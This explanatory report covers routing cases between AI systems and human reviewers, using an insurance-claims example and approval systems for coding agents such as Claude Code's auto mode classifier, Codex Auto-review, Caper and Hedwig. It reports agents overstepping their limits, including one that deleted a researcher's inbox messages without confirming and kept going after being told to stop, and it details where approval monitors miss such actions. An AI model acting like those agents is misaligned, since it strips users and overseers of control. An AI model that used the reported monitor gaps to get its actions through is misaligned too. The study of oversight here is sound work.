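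Alves and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether one-stage training is more accurate than separate training. A clear advantage might have justified its risk. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues showed in theory that their joint method could improve the combined performance of person and AI. The same year, Mao and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for separate training. In an earlier comparison involving several experts, a separately trained system beat a jointly trained one whose probability estimates were poorly calibrated.

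Two-stage training also avoids the cost of retraining the AI, which Soen and colleagues note can be prohibitively expensive for a large modern model. An insurer that rents its AI from a vendor may be unable to retrain it at all, but with two-stage training it can still replace the router.

### When a confidence threshold is good enough

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) shows when a learned rule can improve on a confidence threshold. It studies cascades, in which a small model looks at each case first and may pass it on to a larger one. The same mathematics applies when the second decision-maker is a person.

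Cases can be ranked by how likely the first model is to be wrong, or by how much the second model would improve on the first. If the two rankings are identical, a threshold is as accurate as the best rule at every deferral rate, given accurate probabilities. This happens, for example, when the second model has the same error rate on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested that situation on handwritten digits with a tiny first model and a highly accurate second one, and the threshold was competitive with the learned rules.

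Ranking the insurer's claims from lowest to highest AI confidence puts the hardest first, then the middle group, then the easy ones. Ranking them by the benefit of a review puts the middle group first, then the easy claims, and the hardest last because review makes them worse. Because the rankings differ, no confidence threshold lets the managers get the cost below $15,200 a day. Sending only the hardest claims to adjusters would cost $18,800, more than the $16,800 for using no adjusters.

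Jitkrittum and colleagues found the same failure in two situations that have obvious counterparts among human reviewers. In one, the second model was a specialist trained only on pictures of dogs, while the first model had to recognize a thousand kinds of object. A threshold on the first model's confidence sent difficult pictures to the specialist whether or not they showed dogs, and its accuracy fell well short of an ideal rule's. Comparing the two models' confidence scores would not reliably fix this, because the specialist could give high confidence scores to pictures that contained no dog.

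In the other situation, many of the labels, or recorded answers, in the data were wrong, which made some cases impossible for any model to get right. The threshold wasted deferrals on these cases because it depends only on confidence. A learned rule did significantly better on a set of images with 60% noisy labels. An insurer with ambiguous policy wording would face a similar problem with claims on which even two senior adjusters disagree.

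Each learned rule in these experiments was a small neural network that received only the first model's output: the ten highest probabilities, a measure of how spread out the probabilities were, and the most probable answer. Training took a few minutes on 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Jitkrittum and colleagues had to keep the network small because it easily overfitted, meaning it learned accidents of the training data. Because the network received the most probable answer, part of what it learned may amount to a different threshold for each answer, which a person could also write. The experiments covered only image recognition. Jitkrittum and colleagues cite other work suggesting that confidence can be a good guide in some cascades of language models.

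Bary and colleagues tried to route cases without training a router. Their method uses conformal prediction, which is related to the technique the managers could use to set a tolerated error rate. For each case, it produces a list of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has one entry, the AI's answer stands. If it has several, the software sends the case to the expert who has been best at telling those answers apart. A claim that could be a burst pipe or a slow leak would go to the adjuster with the best record on that distinction, even if a colleague was more accurate overall.

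They tested the method on everyday photographs that 2,571 people had labeled and on images of skin lesions with nine simulated experts. On the photographs, it was about as accurate as the trained routers. On the skin images, it beat all of them with two of the three AI models. When labels were scarce, it needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert, and it cut training time about a hundredfold. Adding an expert requires only a record of their past answers. One setting, the permitted chance that the right answer is missing from the list, also controls how many cases go to people.

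The method decides whether to defer without checking whether the chosen expert is better than the AI. It would therefore send the insurer's hardest claims to adjusters, just as the threshold does. When there are only two possible answers, such as pay or refuse, any list with more than one entry contains both, so every deferred claim goes to the expert who is most accurate overall. The method suits decisions with many possible answers and reviewers with different strengths.

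### Changing the deferral rate without retraining

A router can let the rule owner adjust a threshold. Soen and colleagues train a model once to score each case, then defer the cases on one side of a cutoff to the expert. They base the score on two hypothetical reweightings of the past cases, one favoring cases where the AI has a low loss and the other favoring cases where the expert does. A case goes to the expert if it has much more weight in the expert's version than in the AI's. In one of their two constructions, a cutoff on the ratio of these weights gives exactly the best rule described above.

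For the insurer, such a score would rank claims by how much a review reduces the expected cost of mistakes: $28 for the middle group, $3.20 for the easy claims and minus $10 for the hardest. At a charge of $10 a review, only the middle group goes to adjusters. If the insurer hired equally good reviewers for less and the charge fell to $3, the easy claims would go to them too, without any retraining. In experiments, Soen and colleagues found that their router maintained its performance at different deferral rates. It was competitive with common alternatives and more robust when they corrupted the data in various ways.

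A movable cutoff lets the rule owner control how many cases go to people, but the model still ranks the cases. If managers want people to handle all claims from a flooded town, moving the cutoff won't achieve this unless the model happens to rank those claims together. They would have to add a written rule that applies before the router does.

### Limited reviewers and growing queues

A rule or a small router can usually allocate a claim in a moment, and most of the delay comes from the reviewers' queue. Suppose the adjusters can review 250 claims a day. The threshold rule sends them 300, so the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 20 working days, 1,000 claims are waiting, and a new claim waits four working days for review. The rule keeps sending 300 because none of its conditions depends on the queue. The router, or the rule with the manager's exception, sends 200 and causes no backlog.

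The choice of claims matters even more when there are too few adjusters. If adjusters reviewed every claim equally well, as the managers assumed, the right policy for 200 reviews a day would be to start with the weakest claims. With the adjusters' real accuracy, that policy costs $17,000 a day, $200 more than letting the AI settle everything. Spending the 200 reviews on the middle group instead lowers the cost to $13,200 a day.

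*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that when two agents, human or AI, split a stream of cases and each must take a fixed share, the best allocation gives each agent the cases where its advantage over the other is largest. With more agents, the best rule subtracts a penalty, known as a shadow price, from each agent's expected accuracy and picks the agent with the highest result. The penalty is higher for agents whose time is scarcer.

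If the insurer's adjusters could do only 150 reviews a day, they would have to leave 50 claims from the middle group to the AI. Each of those would cost $30 instead of $12, so the shadow price of a review is $18. That is the most the insurer should pay, on top of the usual $10, for one more review.

Nobody knows the accuracies or prices at the start, so Wu and colleagues' software learns them as it goes. It keeps a counter for each agent that rises when the agent gets more than its share of cases and falls when it gets less. Before each allocation, it subtracts a multiple of the counter from the agent's estimated accuracy, which makes an overused agent less likely to be chosen. Every agent with a share keeps receiving cases, so the software keeps updating its estimate of each one's accuracy.

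Wu and colleagues tested this on data that included medical images, bank marketing data, multiple-choice questions and noisy photographs labeled by people. It consistently made fewer errors than assigning cases at random in the same proportions. On the medical images, two classifiers trained at different hospitals shared cases from a third. When each took half, the error rate was about 23%, lower than either classifier's alone. An optimistic benchmark, which had already learned from all the test cases and had no capacity limits, reached 16%. Because random assignment is a weak baseline, the experiments show that it helps to know which cases suit which agent, but not that a router beats a good threshold or a rule with a few exceptions.

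The software in these experiments also learned the right answer immediately after each case, while an insurer may wait months for a complaint. On the bank data, allocating cases in batches of 100 gave a modest but consistent improvement over allocating them one at a time, because the software could compare cases before using up limited capacity. Very large batches made results worse because they delayed the software's learning, and in a batch of any size the first case has to wait for the last.

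### A fraud team with daily limits

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a system called DeCCaF for analysts whose availability changes from day to day. One model estimates whether an application to open a bank account is fraudulent, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver, a program that searches for the best combination of choices, then assigns a batch of cases within each analyst's limit for that batch. Only this last step uses the limits, so a manager can change them every morning without retraining either model. On their computer, running the solver for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

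They tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications modeled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, and the system then divided these alerts among the analysts and an AI classifier. In the main tests, each analyst and the classifier had to take a tenth of the alerts. In other tests, the shares varied around a tenth. The six scenarios differed in how many honest applications the alert model was set to flag and in the penalty for rejecting an honest applicant. The table shows the average penalty for mistakes per 100 alerts, where accepting one fraudulent application counts as 1. The one-vs-all method is an established form of learning to defer that estimates each analyst's accuracy separately.

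| Honest applications flagged | Cost of rejecting an honest applicant | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

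Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth. One-vs-all, the established method, had no advantage over random assignment in three scenarios, so a buyer can't assume that an established router will help. The comparison did not include a plain confidence threshold, so it is unclear how much of DeCCaF's advantage a simple rule could match.

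The simulated analysts made more mistakes on some kinds of application than on others, but they didn't get tired or change their habits. Alves and colleagues also warn that, with real analysts, a router may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy then falls. A manager who compares analysts by accuracy would then punish the wrong person. The researchers suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare them fairly and collect fresh training data.

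### Letting the queue decide

DeCCaF works within a limit on each batch, but it doesn't account for how many cases are already waiting. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticizes earlier work for neglecting limited human capacity and develops a method for deferring cases to reviewers who have a queue. The method assumes that people's answers are always right, so it wouldn't account for the insurer's problem with the hardest claims.

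*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a customer service system in which a chatbot can attempt each request before it reaches a human agent. Using the chatbot costs money. Requests it doesn't resolve join a queue for their type, and the single human agent can serve only one queue at a time. The software has to decide when to use the chatbot and which queue the agent should serve next, while still learning how well the chatbot and the agent handle each type of request.

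The resulting policy uses the chatbot for a request when r × p × Q is at least V. Here r is the penalty for leaving a request of this type unresolved, p is the estimated chance that the chatbot resolves it, Q is the number of such requests already waiting, and V sets how much weight the chatbot's cost gets. The agent serves the queue with the highest product of penalty, queue length and estimated speed. While evidence is scarce, the software uses optimistic estimates for both the chatbot and the agent, so it tries options with little data.

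In one of the simulated services, the chatbot could resolve 82% of one type of request, with a penalty of 2.3. For a run of 10,000 requests, the theory's recommended V is 100. Once the estimates have settled, the chatbot therefore starts taking this type when 54 such requests are waiting. For another type, with a resolution rate of only 25% and a penalty of 0.9, it starts when 445 are waiting.

Montanari and colleagues prove that the policy's extra cost over the best policy for someone who knew all the probabilities in advance grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the extra cost per request shrinks toward zero. They also prove that the backlog grows more slowly than the number of requests if the chatbot and the agent together have some spare capacity. This doesn't guarantee short waits, as the 445 requests show.

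In simulations, the policy had lower costs than leaving the chatbot always on or always off, and than a version of itself without the optimistic estimates. The always-off policy was certain to do worse, because without the chatbot the agent would have faced about two and a half times as much work as one person could do. The always-on and always-off policies also ignored queue lengths when choosing whom to serve next. None of the comparison policies used a fixed limit on the queue, which a sensible manager would probably try first.

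The model fits a help desk better than an insurer, because it assumes everyone can see when the chatbot has failed. An AI that wrongly refuses a claim closes the file, so the claim never reaches the adjusters' queue. An insurer would have to add the cost of such mistakes to the price of using the AI.

With that correction, the managers can write a queue condition themselves. Suppose a storm doubles the number of claims, so that 400 from the middle group arrive each day and the adjusters can review 250. The managers could add a rule that the AI settles middle-group claims whenever 250 are already waiting. No customer would then wait much more than a day for an adjuster, and the 150 extra claims settled by the AI would cost the insurer $18 each, or $2,700 a day. Identical claims might go to an adjuster one day and the AI the next, so the software would have to record the queue length with every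 allocation.

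## Having the AI propose and a person approve

Fixed rules and routers both place a claim without asking anyone. If the insurer wants a person to agree first, the AI must show a supervisor each proposal and wait for her answer. All 1,000 daily claims, including the 700 easy ones, then pass through her queue before anyone works on them.

If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to read and answer each proposal, approvals take 8.3 hours a day, which leaves no time for lunch or for a claim that needs a closer look. At $60 an hour, the insurer pays $500 a day for her approvals. In the first version of the claims example, where adjusters were right on 95% of every kind of claim, moving a middle-group claim from the AI to an adjuster saved $10. The supervisor would have to correct 50 such mistakes a day to cover her cost, and an AI that follows the 0.90 threshold wouldn't make any. She is worth the money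 only if she knows things that aren't reflected in the scores, such as the similar claim from the same address in the spring.

### Consent and veto

A proposal that needs consent takes effect only once the approver says yes, while one subject to a veto takes effect unless the approver objects within a time limit. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Both give the supervisor much the same power while she is at her desk. When she is out, every claim waits if her consent is required, but goes through as proposed if she only has a veto.

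The choice depends on which of those failures does less harm. Sending a claim to an adjuster needlessly wastes one review, so a veto is enough there. A payment is harder to reverse. But some hours usually pass between the decision to pay and the bank transfer, so the insurer could use that time as the veto period and require consent only for its largest claims. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests something similar for AI agents. A reversible action would start after a short countdown, and the user could cancel it before then or undo it afterwards.

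A veto also needs software that can stop the action. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and kept going when she told it to stop.

A veto also doesn't reduce the supervisor's reading. Checking all 1,000 proposals still takes her 8.3 hours. If she checks only some, the records will look the same for a claim she accepted and one she never opened, unless the software logs which files she opened.

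### Approving claims, batches, plans or rules

The supervisor can save time by approving something larger than a single claim. The times in this table are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

| What she approves | How often | Time needed | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim | 1,000 times a day | 8.3 hours a day, at 30 seconds each | Anything, once she starts to skim |
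| Batches of 50 similar claims | 20 times a day | 1 hour 40 minutes a day, at 5 minutes each | One odd claim in a batch |
| A plan for the day's claims | Once a day | 15 minutes a day | Claims that arrive later and don't fit the plan |
| A change to the rule | When the AI proposes one | One meeting per change | Kinds of claim that nobody foresaw |

Approving a rule change takes the least time, and its effects last the longest. For example, the AI could propose the exception that a claims manager worked out earlier, which lets it keep every claim it scores below 0.70. It can attach a list of the past claims that would have moved and the expected saving of $2,000 a day. Five managers might spend an hour reviewing the proposal, and they can ask for more checks, change the 0.70 or refuse. If they agree, software applies the new rule without anyone approving individual claims. Fixed rules then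 allocate the claims again, but the AI drafts the rules. The managers should look hardest at proposals that give the AI more cases, because the AI's estimate of its own accuracy is part of the evidence for them.

### Coding agents and approval fatigue

Software developers have more experience with approvals than insurers do. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. If the agent asks permission for an action and the developer clicks yes, that click approves the action and also leaves the case with the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried written permission rules, prompts to the user and, since 2026, approval by a second AI.

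In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which can mean hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

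A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97. Reported incidents are better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 involving AI agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead without a prompt, for example because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some incidents had both problems.

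More attention would not have helped much with those 31. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares how existing tools ask for approval. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after, accompany edits and plans. The most common prompt asks about a single command and shows only that command, on one line. A developer may be able to judge the command from that line, but most other people can't.

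Approvals are also hard to interpret afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving may be acting from habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the work rather than from increased trust in the agent. The effect of a refusal can be unclear too. One practitioner refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

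### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on all plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the checks in order, and the first one that applies to an action determines the outcome.

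1. **The user's rules.** A written rule can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. When auto mode starts, the software sets aside any rule broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. **Safe tools and edits inside the project.** The agent can read and search files and edit those in its working folder without review. Developers normally keep earlier versions of project files, so they can inspect and undo these edits. Changes to certain sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, go to the classifier instead.
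3. **The classifier.** It judges everything else, including most commands and network requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If that stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

In March, Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for its proposals.

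When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told and looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can retry the action by hand, but the agent doesn't wait for that. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session total keeps rising until it triggers a pause. If no user is present to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

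The classifier therefore replaces the human approver and seldom sends a case to a person. If the insurer copied this, a second AI would check the first AI's proposals and send the bad ones back with an instruction to reconsider. The supervisor would usually get involved only after three refusals in a row.

A user who wants to review certain actions before they run has to write a rule that requires a prompt. The rule works even in auto mode, because the software checks it before the classifier runs. Anthropic's example is a rule that prompts the user before the agent uploads code to a shared repository. Such a rule matches the opening words of a command, so it can miss the same action worded differently. A more reliable check needs a small program that inspects the whole command.

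Claude Code can also propose changes to the rules themselves. On request, it reads the project and recent sessions and drafts a list of places the classifier should trust, sometimes with new rules. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, but can edit single entries afterwards. One approval then replaces hundreds, but a user who likes nine entries will probably accept a doubtful tenth. The insurer's managers should be able to remove single entries before they vote.

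### Codex Auto-review

Codex starts in a sandbox, where the agent can work on certain files and run commands without approval but can't reach the network. The agent has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. When Auto-review is on, a separate AI agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a reviewer swap, since the sandbox and the list of actions that need approval stay the same.

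*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a review. The reviewing AI approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At 30 seconds per prompt, a person would need six hours to answer all 720 but only a minute and a half to answer those three.

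The sandbox, a fixed rule, removed 93% of the decisions before any AI review. OpenAI accordingly advises users with too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, by setting narrow permissions for the folders and commands they use often. Likewise, if our insurer's supervisor accepts 99 of every 100 proposals about small leaks, the managers should consider writing a rule for small leaks.

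In tests on artificial cases, the reviewing AI stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. It also approved 99.1% of sampled real requests that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues present the second figure as a measure of convenience. It shouldn't be read as a measure of safety, because users approve nearly everything. They also say that Auto-review offers no guarantees, and it doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

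Codex interrupts the agent if the reviewing AI denies 3 actions in a row, or 10 of the last 50 it reviewed, during a single request. The user can then override a single denial, but the retry goes back to the reviewing AI, which can refuse again if the policy puts that kind of action beyond the user's authority. A company can write part of that policy, and its version takes precedence over an employee's. The user is therefore no longer the final approver, so it matters who can edit the policy when judging such an arrangement.

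### What people and the classifier caught

Anthropic compared the two kinds of approver in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

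The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got that far may have been clicking fast from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain why people approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved more than four out of five.

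Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when people let it work for longer, so the company had an interest in this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder. The study also gives no rate of false alarms, and the easiest way to get a high catch rate is to accept more of them, although the March test suggests that the classifier's rate is low. Correcting for these problems could raise the human figure a good deal, but it would have to rise more than sixfold to reach 89%.

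Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

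The classifier looks worse in the March test, for which Anthropic collected 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Employees working on their own projects had caught and refused some of the 52 actions, and people flagged the others later. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a clear improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully.

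In August, Anthropic still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. That advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, unless the review is a different activity from the clicking in the study. Such reviews probably have to be rare and expected, with enough time to look things up.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

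Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Evidently they can disagree with the agent when the question is worth their time. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent proposes to do, and it usually arrives before the work has started, when it is still easy to change.

However, the two percentages measure different things. A developer who rejects a plan in Claude Code is often asking for a revision, and may simply prefer a different method. The 39% shows that people engage with the plans, but we don't know how often they would catch a dangerous step, because nobody has published a test that plants one.

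A person who approves a plan also decides how much of the work to leave to the AI. Anthropic lets a developer accept a plan and continue in auto mode, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or send it back with comments. She can therefore choose how closely to supervise a task after seeing what it involves. An insurance supervisor approving a plan for the day's storm claims could similarly ask to see the claims from one street and leave the rest to the AI.

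Developers seem to want checkpoints of about this size. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. They also cite an experiment with 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

### Sending doubtful actions to a person

A classifier could pass doubtful actions to the user instead of refusing them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions an AI model escalated. A third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing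 "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Total time per person | Excess actions that people approved when asked | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% | 60% |
| AI model escalates some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% | 54% |
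| Person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 67% | 40% |

The model escalated all seven excess actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. They had fewer prompts than the first group and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked no more excess actions than that group did. The standing rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two excess actions without stopping any part of the task, but only 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose it.

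Some of these approvals were reasonable. One excess action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group allowed. Even excluding that call, people in the second group approved 40% of what the model had escalated. The money and messages weren't real, and the experiment was too short to cause much fatigue. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an insurer shouldn't judge its approval process by whether the supervisor feels in charge.

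If a classifier correctly stops an action and an ordinary user then decides the case, the user may wrongly approve it. That is a reason to let the classifier refuse, as Claude Code and Codex do. The alternative is to send the case to somebody with the time and knowledge to judge it. Yan's participants had no special training and were not told why the model had stopped the action. An insurance adjuster who had the file and the model's reason might do better, though the experiment can't confirm this.

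### Judging what an action does

An approver, human or AI, often can't judge a command from its text alone. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how the project is set up. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compares approval systems that deal with this in different ways. The paper's own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which connections the command tried to make. An AI approver then compares this short report with what the user asked for. Caper keeps the changes if the approver accepts them; otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

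They tested it on 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a request could cause harm. They also built 102 tasks in which the harm came from a tool that the command called. Each of these 102 had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a safe version was a false alarm.

| System | Harm in 682 general tasks | Harm in 102 tasks with a harmful tool | False alarms on safe twins |
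|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | none possible |
| Auto mode, with other companies' models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

None of the six existing systems in the comparison had a harm rate below 14.8% on the general tasks. The auto mode figures don't describe the product Anthropic's customers use, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which share the same agent and approver model, so the difference in their results comes from the approval method. The researchers left out Codex because most of the harms would have happened inside its sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They also designed the second set of tasks around the weakness that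 Caper addresses, and ran each system only once per task.

A further test examined whether information about effects helped the approver tell harmful tasks from safe ones or only made it more cautious. Without a report of effects, the approver let harm through in 17.6% of the tasks with a harmful tool and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With a model's prediction of the effects, it let harm through in only 3.9% but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the observed effects, it let harm through in 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The prediction made the approver cautious about both kinds of task, and only the observed effects let it tell them apart.

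Observation adds little time for commands that stay on one computer. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the trial run added roughly half a second to an approved command. But software can't undo an email or a bank transfer, so Caper has to keep such effects inside the isolated copy. It also covers only commands.

The comparison had no human approvers, so it's unclear how much a report of effects would help a person. It ought to help with prompts that nobody can interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation where recovery is hard. The insurer could similarly show the supervisor what a proposal would lead to. "Send claim to AI" gives her very little to judge. She could judge the proposal better if she saw the amount the AI intends to pay,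 its record on similar claims and the time left to stop the transfer.

### Learning when to ask

Hedwig, a May 2026 coding agent by Shukla and colleagues, learns from a developer's past answers when to ask for approval. It first checks fixed limits, such as a ban on changes to a certain folder. A small statistical model then scores each remaining action from 13 features, including the size of the change, its possible reach, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig lists them for inspection afterwards. It stops and asks the developer about actions that score below 0.20.

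The middle band is a useful addition to consent and veto. The developer can look at the actions in this band together when she has time, although they will already have happened. She can also stop trusting Hedwig with one subject, such as changes to the program's public interface. Hedwig will then ask about all of those changes again but keep what it has learned about other subjects.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. After training on the invented decisions of a cautious developer, Hedwig asked 6 questions, including all 4 that an AI judge considered necessary. Claude Code, with the same developer's wishes written into its instructions, asked 2 of those 4. When the invented developer was permissive, Hedwig asked 4 unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Each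 condition ran once and no real developer took part, so the test shows that the mechanism works but provides little evidence of how well.

A more serious difficulty is that Hedwig treats approvals as evidence of trust. In the test, it interpreted an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones. If a tired developer stopped reading the prompts and approved 50 of them, Hedwig would learn to stop asking her about those things. Hedwig does record how carefully a developer reviews changes, which may reduce the problem, but nobody has tested that on real people.

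Yan proposes a safer use of the same records, in which the system detects a pattern and suggests a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one colleague, the system could offer to stop asking about that colleague but still ask about new recipients. Similarly, once the insurer's supervisor has accepted 400 proposals in a row to settle small leak claims, the AI could propose a rule for settling them. Before agreeing, the managers could have an adjuster check a random 50 of those claims to find out whether the supervisor had made mistakes by approving them too quickly.

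## Choosing between the designs: experiments that changed who allocates

To find out whether people or software allocate better, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only the allocator. Few experiments do this. In two that did, one with Lego kits and one with photographs, software allocated better than people who chose case by case. A fact-checking experiment compared several ways of dividing the same statements between people and an AI, but didn't let people choose. In the photograph and fact-checking experiments, the software applied thresholds that the researchers had set, so the results support fixed rules at least as much as AI routing.

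### Dividing the work on a Lego model

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues asked each of 24 people from around a university to assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each team had 16 tasks, eight to fetch and inspect a kit of parts and eight to build one. The robot could only fetch, while the participant and the assistant could do both. The workers shared two fetching stations and had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

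Each participant tried three arrangements, in an order that varied from person to person. In one, the participant wrote down who would do each task. In another, the participant picked their own tasks and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot's scheduling program assigned every task. The program always decided the order of the tasks, so the arrangements differed only in who allocated the work.

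| Who allocates | Planning time | Assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Participant picks own tasks, robot assigns the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The robot saved 347 seconds compared with the participant, but 285 of those came from faster planning. Its better allocation shortened assembly by only about 11%. An insurer would also avoid most of the planning time if its managers wrote a rule once and let software apply it.

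People who allocated tasks gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people's will. In a second experiment, a person working at the same pace replaced the robot, and participants who picked only their own tasks took about 11% less work than the program would have given them. They left more work to a human colleague than to an equally fast robot. A supervisor with the same habit would keep giving adjusters claims that the AI could settle just as well.

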